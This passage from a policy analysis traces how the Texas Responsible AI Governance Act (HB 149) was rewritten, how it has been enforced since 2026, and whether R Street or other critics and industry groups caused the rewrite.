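The quotation doesn't include his reasons, and by then the bill no longer contained the original viewpoint ban. Some of the remaining text could explain his concern about speech. The law bans AI systems meant to encourage suicide, violence or crime, as well as chatbots that describe sexual conduct while imitating a child. As late as 20 May, the chatbot ban covered any chatbot "capable of" such conversations. On the commercial side, the law applies to companies of any size with customers in Texas and keeps the $200,000 maximum fine.

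"Excessive" is still a strong word for the rewritten law, which mostly requires companies to avoid causing certain harms on purpose and gives them 60 days to fix a curable violation. The criticism makes more sense as an objection to any state regulating AI, the position Thierer presented to Congress.

### The attorney general's powers

The rewrite gave the attorney general more power. In the first two versions he needed "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was breaking the law before he could demand information. Under HB 149 he needs only one complaint submitted through a website. Ferraro and Saber, both lawyers in private practice, give the example of a Texan who complains that a chatbot has censored him. The complaint would not have to be sworn or verified, yet the attorney general could demand documents from both the chatbot's developer and the Texas company that offers it.

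The attorney general can ask for information about a system's purpose, deployment, inputs, outputs, performance, known limitations and safeguards. The wording comes largely from the impact assessments in HB 1709, and the main omission is the analysis of discrimination risks. Capriglione had replaced much of the mandatory written assessment with questions that companies might have to answer.

That is a real concession to R Street's view that regulators should wait for a sign of harm, but it may save companies less work than it appears to. Ferraro and Saber advise companies to keep up-to-date answers to these questions, which would leave a cautious company with something like an impact assessment. Small companies, which the earlier versions exempted, would be wise to do the same.

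The attorney general can use the new power only after receiving a complaint. Penalties are also hard to impose, because companies have a 60-day cure period and a defence if they discover a violation through testing or users' feedback, or through internal review while following a recognised risk framework. Ferraro and Saber expect many companies to face review and few to face punishment, which seems right.

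### Enforcement and lawsuits since January 2026

On 5 June, Driscoll (2026) reported in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* that the state had sued no one under the law and imposed no penalties. The AI Council had issued no guidance, and no sandbox participants had been announced. Part of the reason may be that the attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to open the complaints website, and his power to investigate under the law depends on complaints made there.

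No enforcement action under TRAIGA is publicly known as of early December 2026. Investigations could be under way without any announcement.

Attorney General Ken Paxton has pursued technology companies under other laws instead. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* describes a May 2026 suit accusing Netflix of violating the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. On 23 October, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He brought the case under the deceptive trade practices laws and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026).

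The OpenAI case concerns harms that TRAIGA also mentions. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, quotes Paxton's office blaming ChatGPT for encouraging suicides and helping mass shooters. To win under TRAIGA, Paxton would have to show that OpenAI intentionally aimed at such results. Driscoll points out that the older law has a lower threshold of proof.

This gives some support to Thierer's argument that states could already act against harmful AI without a special law. But he might not welcome the result, because Paxton has asked the court to make OpenAI get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator. That would be much closer to a "permission slip" than anything in the autumn 2024 draft.

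The constitutional challenge Thierer predicted does not appear to have come either. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado over its high-risk law before that state repealed it. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports six constitutional claims, including that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force xAI to change its training data and instructions. Texas had dropped the duties most vulnerable to that argument, as well as the viewpoint ban. Companies have also had little reason to challenge a law that nobody has enforced against them.

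### Thierer's case for federal preemption

After Congress abandoned the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, Thierer argued for preemption. His 18 September testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer, 2025), criticised AI regulation in California, New York and Colorado but did not discuss the Texas law.

He asked Congress to take over regulating the most advanced models and to stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias. He reasoned that a company serving the whole country has to follow the strictest state's rules, so one or two large states can set national policy. He also argued that dozens of different definitions of "high risk" or "substantial factor" would discourage development even if the rules weren't strict. He would still let states punish harmful uses of AI under their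 general laws, run sandboxes and regulate AI in policing, schools and elections.

TRAIGA no longer contained most of what Thierer wanted Congress to forbid. His plan might still affect the law's bans, because they cover developing AI systems as well as using them, and he wanted states to concentrate on use.

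## What the record shows about who caused the rewrite

Neither Capriglione nor R Street appears to have said publicly that R Street's campaign led to the rewrite. The evidence is circumstantial, and most of it fits several explanations.

### The hearings on HB 149

R Street does not appear in the official record of either hearing on HB 149. Capriglione chaired the House committee that heard the bill on 26 March 2025. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List HB 149* (2025) for the House hearing lists only one witness against the bill, James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation and the advocacy group Cicero Action testified in favour. The Texas Association of Business and TechNet, which represents technology companies, testified "on" the bill, meaning they took no side.

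The Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025) contains four written comments, none of them from R Street. In one, a trade association for market researchers supported HB 149 partly because its sandbox would avoid "European-style Precautionary Principle regulation". The precautionary principle is an old idea in European law, so the association need not have taken the phrase from Thierer, though it sounds like him.

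R Street is also not on the Texas Legislature's list for the Senate hearing on 1 May. Nobody registered against the bill there, and Americans for Prosperity, which had previously opposed it, was now neutral.

These records are incomplete. NetChoice says it submitted testimony to the House committee, but it appears in neither the witness list nor the comments, so R Street could also have written to legislators without being recorded. Both hearings also came after the rewrite. The Transparency Coalition's *Legislative update* had forecast a late February hearing for HB 1709, the version Capriglione abandoned, but none took place, so there is no list of who opposed that bill.

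The hearings are more useful for tracing later changes. Czerniawski (2025) objected to the ban on political viewpoint discrimination, and four weeks later the House replaced it. His organisation then stopped opposing the bill. NetChoice had made the same complaint, so even here it is uncertain who deserves the credit. But R Street has no comparable case in Texas of an objection on the record followed by a matching amendment.

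The public record shows a much more direct effort by R Street in Virginia than in Texas. On 27 January 2025, Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, raised with a House subcommittee many of the objections he had made to the Texas draft. Thierer and Melvin then asked for a veto in *R Street Institute Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin*. Caroli's article for CSIS put R Street among the bill's staunchest opponents. None of this proves that R Street persuaded Youngkin.

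### Capriglione's explanation

Capriglione said little when he filed the new bill. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* instead quoted Spencer Ward, the executive director of Capriglione's technology caucus, who called the bill "a better reflection of the stakeholder input" from various groups over the previous few months but did not name the groups. A month earlier, Capriglione was still defending the original bill, telling the same outlet that Texans had "valid reasons" to demand accountability for AI's effects.

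R Street's two texts were probably not enough to change Capriglione's mind. He filed HB 1709 two weeks after the coalition letter, with the high-risk regime intact, and defended it for at least another month. The texts could have had a delayed effect, but something that happened in early 2025 is more likely to have prompted the rewrite.

The best evidence that Capriglione responded to R Street is a smaller change in HB 1709, which replaced "contributing factor", a phrase Thierer had attacked, with "substantial factor". But the draft already used "substantial factor" in one place, so Capriglione may have been making the text consistent. The change wouldn't have satisfied Thierer, who listed "substantial factors" in his Virginia testimony among terms he found "remarkably ambiguous".

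After Abbott signed HB 149, Capriglione told IAPP that Colorado regulates high-risk uses of AI, whereas Texas tries to prevent and respond to harm from misuse. He said he "didn't want to be overburdensome" and mentioned "listening to industry". In April he had described the bill to NY1 (2025) as "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk. These remarks are weak evidence of his motives, because a sponsor has an obvious reason to present a retreat as a considered choice, but industry was the only outside influence he singled out to IAPP.

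Inside Privacy reported that Capriglione released the draft after nearly a year of input from industry. Sherri Greenberg, a former state representative who took part in his stakeholder meetings, discussed HB 1709 in The Texas Tribune's *Texas attempts to regulate AI* (2025), a podcast released ten days before the rewrite. She regarded the bill as a starting point and expected amendments. Capriglione may have too, although replacing a bill's central scheme is more than an ordinary amendment.

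The Texas Public Policy Foundation probably had better access to Capriglione than R Street did. Polonetsky had said that Capriglione worked on the bill with the foundation, and the foundation's Dunmoyer supported HB 149 at both hearings. In the foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149*, Dunmoyer credited Capriglione and "hundreds of stakeholders". It is unclear whether the foundation asked for the high-risk regime to be removed, but Dunmoyer said in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* that the new bill "provides what the industry has asked for".

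The same article traces the sandbox in HB 149 to a recommendation by a legislative committee on AI. R Street wanted to keep the sandbox, but it was in the draft before Thierer wrote about it.

### Other critics with the same arguments

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, published a longer and more careful attack on the autumn 2024 draft in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He objected to the repeated paperwork, liability for disparate impact, and a council whose rules would have the force of law. He also noticed details that Thierer missed, including the exemption for small businesses and the twice-yearly assessments.

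Ball's most original point concerned the draft's ban on systems capable of inferring emotions without consent. He pointed out that every language model can do this, so the bill, read literally, would have outlawed GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. HB 149 does not include the ban. Ball deserves more credit for that change than R Street, whose article focused on the paperwork, but anyone who compared the draft with a real chatbot could have found the same problem.

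In his second essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished, he wrote that HB 1709 kept most of the draft's fundamental flaws and that its open-source exemption was close to nonsensical.

Two other critics wrote about HB 1709 before the rewrite. In Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts argued that the bill regulated speculative uses of AI instead of actual harms. For example, a company forbidden to run a social scoring scheme with AI could still run one without it. He wanted legislators to ban specific harmful activities, whatever technology people used. HB 149 consists largely of bans, so it is closer to his advice than to the Utah model R Street preferred, although its bans apply only to AI.

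Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* made the fullest case about existing law, citing federal statutes on credit and employment. It was less reliable on the bill itself, warning of private lawsuits over banned uses when Capriglione had already removed the provision for such lawsuits from the text.

| R Street's point | Others who made it before the rewrite |
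| --- | --- |
| Existing law already forbids discrimination | Reason Foundation, Omaar |
| The paperwork is too heavy | Ball, Roberts, Reason Foundation |
| Important terms are vague | Ball, Roberts, Reason Foundation |
| The AI Council is too powerful | Ball |
| The open-source exemption is inadequate | Ball |
| Smaller firms would suffer | Roberts, Reason Foundation |
| The bill follows Europe | Ball, Roberts, Reason Foundation |
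| The bill came from the multistate working group | Ball, Reason Foundation |

R Street's most distinctive proposal was the ALEC model act, and Capriglione adopted at most a small part of it. Praise for Utah was more common. Czerniawski, for example, recommended the state's learning laboratory and sandbox to the House committee.

The critics also read one another. Thierer cited Ball twice in his Virginia testimony, so even an argument that reached Capriglione through R Street could have started elsewhere. Czerniawski described the rewrite fairly when he said Capriglione had removed provisions "flagged by numerous groups, including ours".

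Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist with influence among Texas Republicans, had attacked the bill as a threat to jobs and a gift to China. According to the Tribune's podcast, he then said he had met "relevant leaders in Texas" who agreed that conservatives must block new AI regulatory agencies. Three weeks after the podcast, Cicero Action, the advocacy arm of a think tank he founded, testified for HB 149. The rewrite did remove the council's power to make rules, but Lonsdale's account is the only evidence of what happened at the meeting, and the podcast doesn't identify the leaders.

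### The change in Washington and the Virginia veto

Federal policy changed while Capriglione was still defending HB 1709. On 23 January 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, replacing President Joe Biden's approach. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", as the R Street Institute recounted in its March analysis. Neither bound Texas, but they made it awkward for a Republican to sponsor a bill that critics already called European. The Reason Foundation soon quoted Vance in arguing against HB 1709.

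Ball had already written in his second essay that he would struggle to invent legislation that conflicted more with Republican leaders' priorities. Pluribus News wrote that the free-market criticisms "gained more currency" because of Trump's policy and fear of Chinese competition. The Transparency Coalition's *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) dated the backlash to February, when Capriglione's fellow Republicans "felt the weather change". The coalition had supported HB 1709 and had its own reasons to blame Trump and the technology lobby, but its dates fit Capriglione's behaviour.

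Robert Brown, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, suggested that Texas may have scaled the bill back to persuade Congress not to block state AI laws altogether. That motive doesn't explain the March rewrite well. Capriglione told IAPP that he had filed the bill and done most of the work on it before Congress proposed its moratorium, which he opposed.

Youngkin's veto of the similar Virginia bill can't have caused the rewrite, because it came on 24 March, ten days after Capriglione filed HB 149. It may have helped opponents afterwards, since Czerniawski quoted the veto message to the House committee two days later. The legislature's 14 March deadline for filing bills explains the date of the rewrite.

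### Who got the credit

Most outside accounts attribute the rewrite to a broad group. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* says industry pushback led Capriglione to start again. Biometric Update's *Texas charts independent path on AI regulation; awaits governor’s okay* attributes the narrower law to "months of political negotiation and industry lobbying". The Transparency Coalition's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) mentions both the technology industry and free-market groups. Pluribus News puts more weight on free-market and libertarian groups. It quotes Thierer as one of the original bill's critics but does not say he caused the change.

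R Street also claimed no credit in its March analysis, which said that the original bill had "attracted widespread opposition." In *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2025), a podcast recorded just after the Virginia veto, Thierer suggested that Capriglione had revised the bill because smaller companies could not cope with dozens of different state laws, and again named no group. Advocates sometimes keep quiet about their influence to avoid embarrassing a legislator, so this silence doesn't prove that R Street had none.

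The most likely explanation for the rewrite is that industry and free-market opposition, which R Street had joined early, became much harder for a Republican sponsor to resist after January. R Street may have helped make the bill unpopular among conservatives, but so many others were making the same arguments that Capriglione would probably have rewritten it anyway.

### Complaints that the rewrite went too far

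Some groups had been pushing for stronger consumer protections. In January 2025 the Consumer Federation of America testified to the multistate working group about the Texas bill and two other proposals. It warned against overbroad exemptions and called for a private right to sue (Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*, 2025). Capriglione gave consumers no such right in HB 149 and removed most of the duties they might have sued over.

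The Transparency Coalition regretted the loss of what it called "substantial protections", especially the duty of reasonable care. It also warned that a developer's intent to cause harm would be very hard to prove. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) noted that, as a result, nobody has to check whether an AI system produces discriminatory results. This is the most serious objection to the rewrite, because a company that never tests its software is unlikely to discover an accidental bias.

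Other consumer advocates were less hostile. Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital-rights group, told The Texas Tribune that he liked the new bill's focus on "real harms" but wanted citizens to be able to sue. At the Senate hearing, Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed, a public-interest group, worried that regulators might notice problems in the sandbox only after people had suffered. The Dallas Express reported that she suggested giving the AI Council the power to examine participants. No consumer or civil-rights group registered against HB 149 at either hearing.

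Some conservatives thought Capriglione had not retreated far enough. Republican Representative Brian Harrison told NY1 that even HB 149 was "hyper regulatory" and would put the country at a disadvantage against China. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* says the group recommended voting against the bill. But the Transparency Coalition, despite its regrets, urged Abbott to sign it. Its co-founder Jai Jaisimha called the bill "an important first step", according to Pluribus News.
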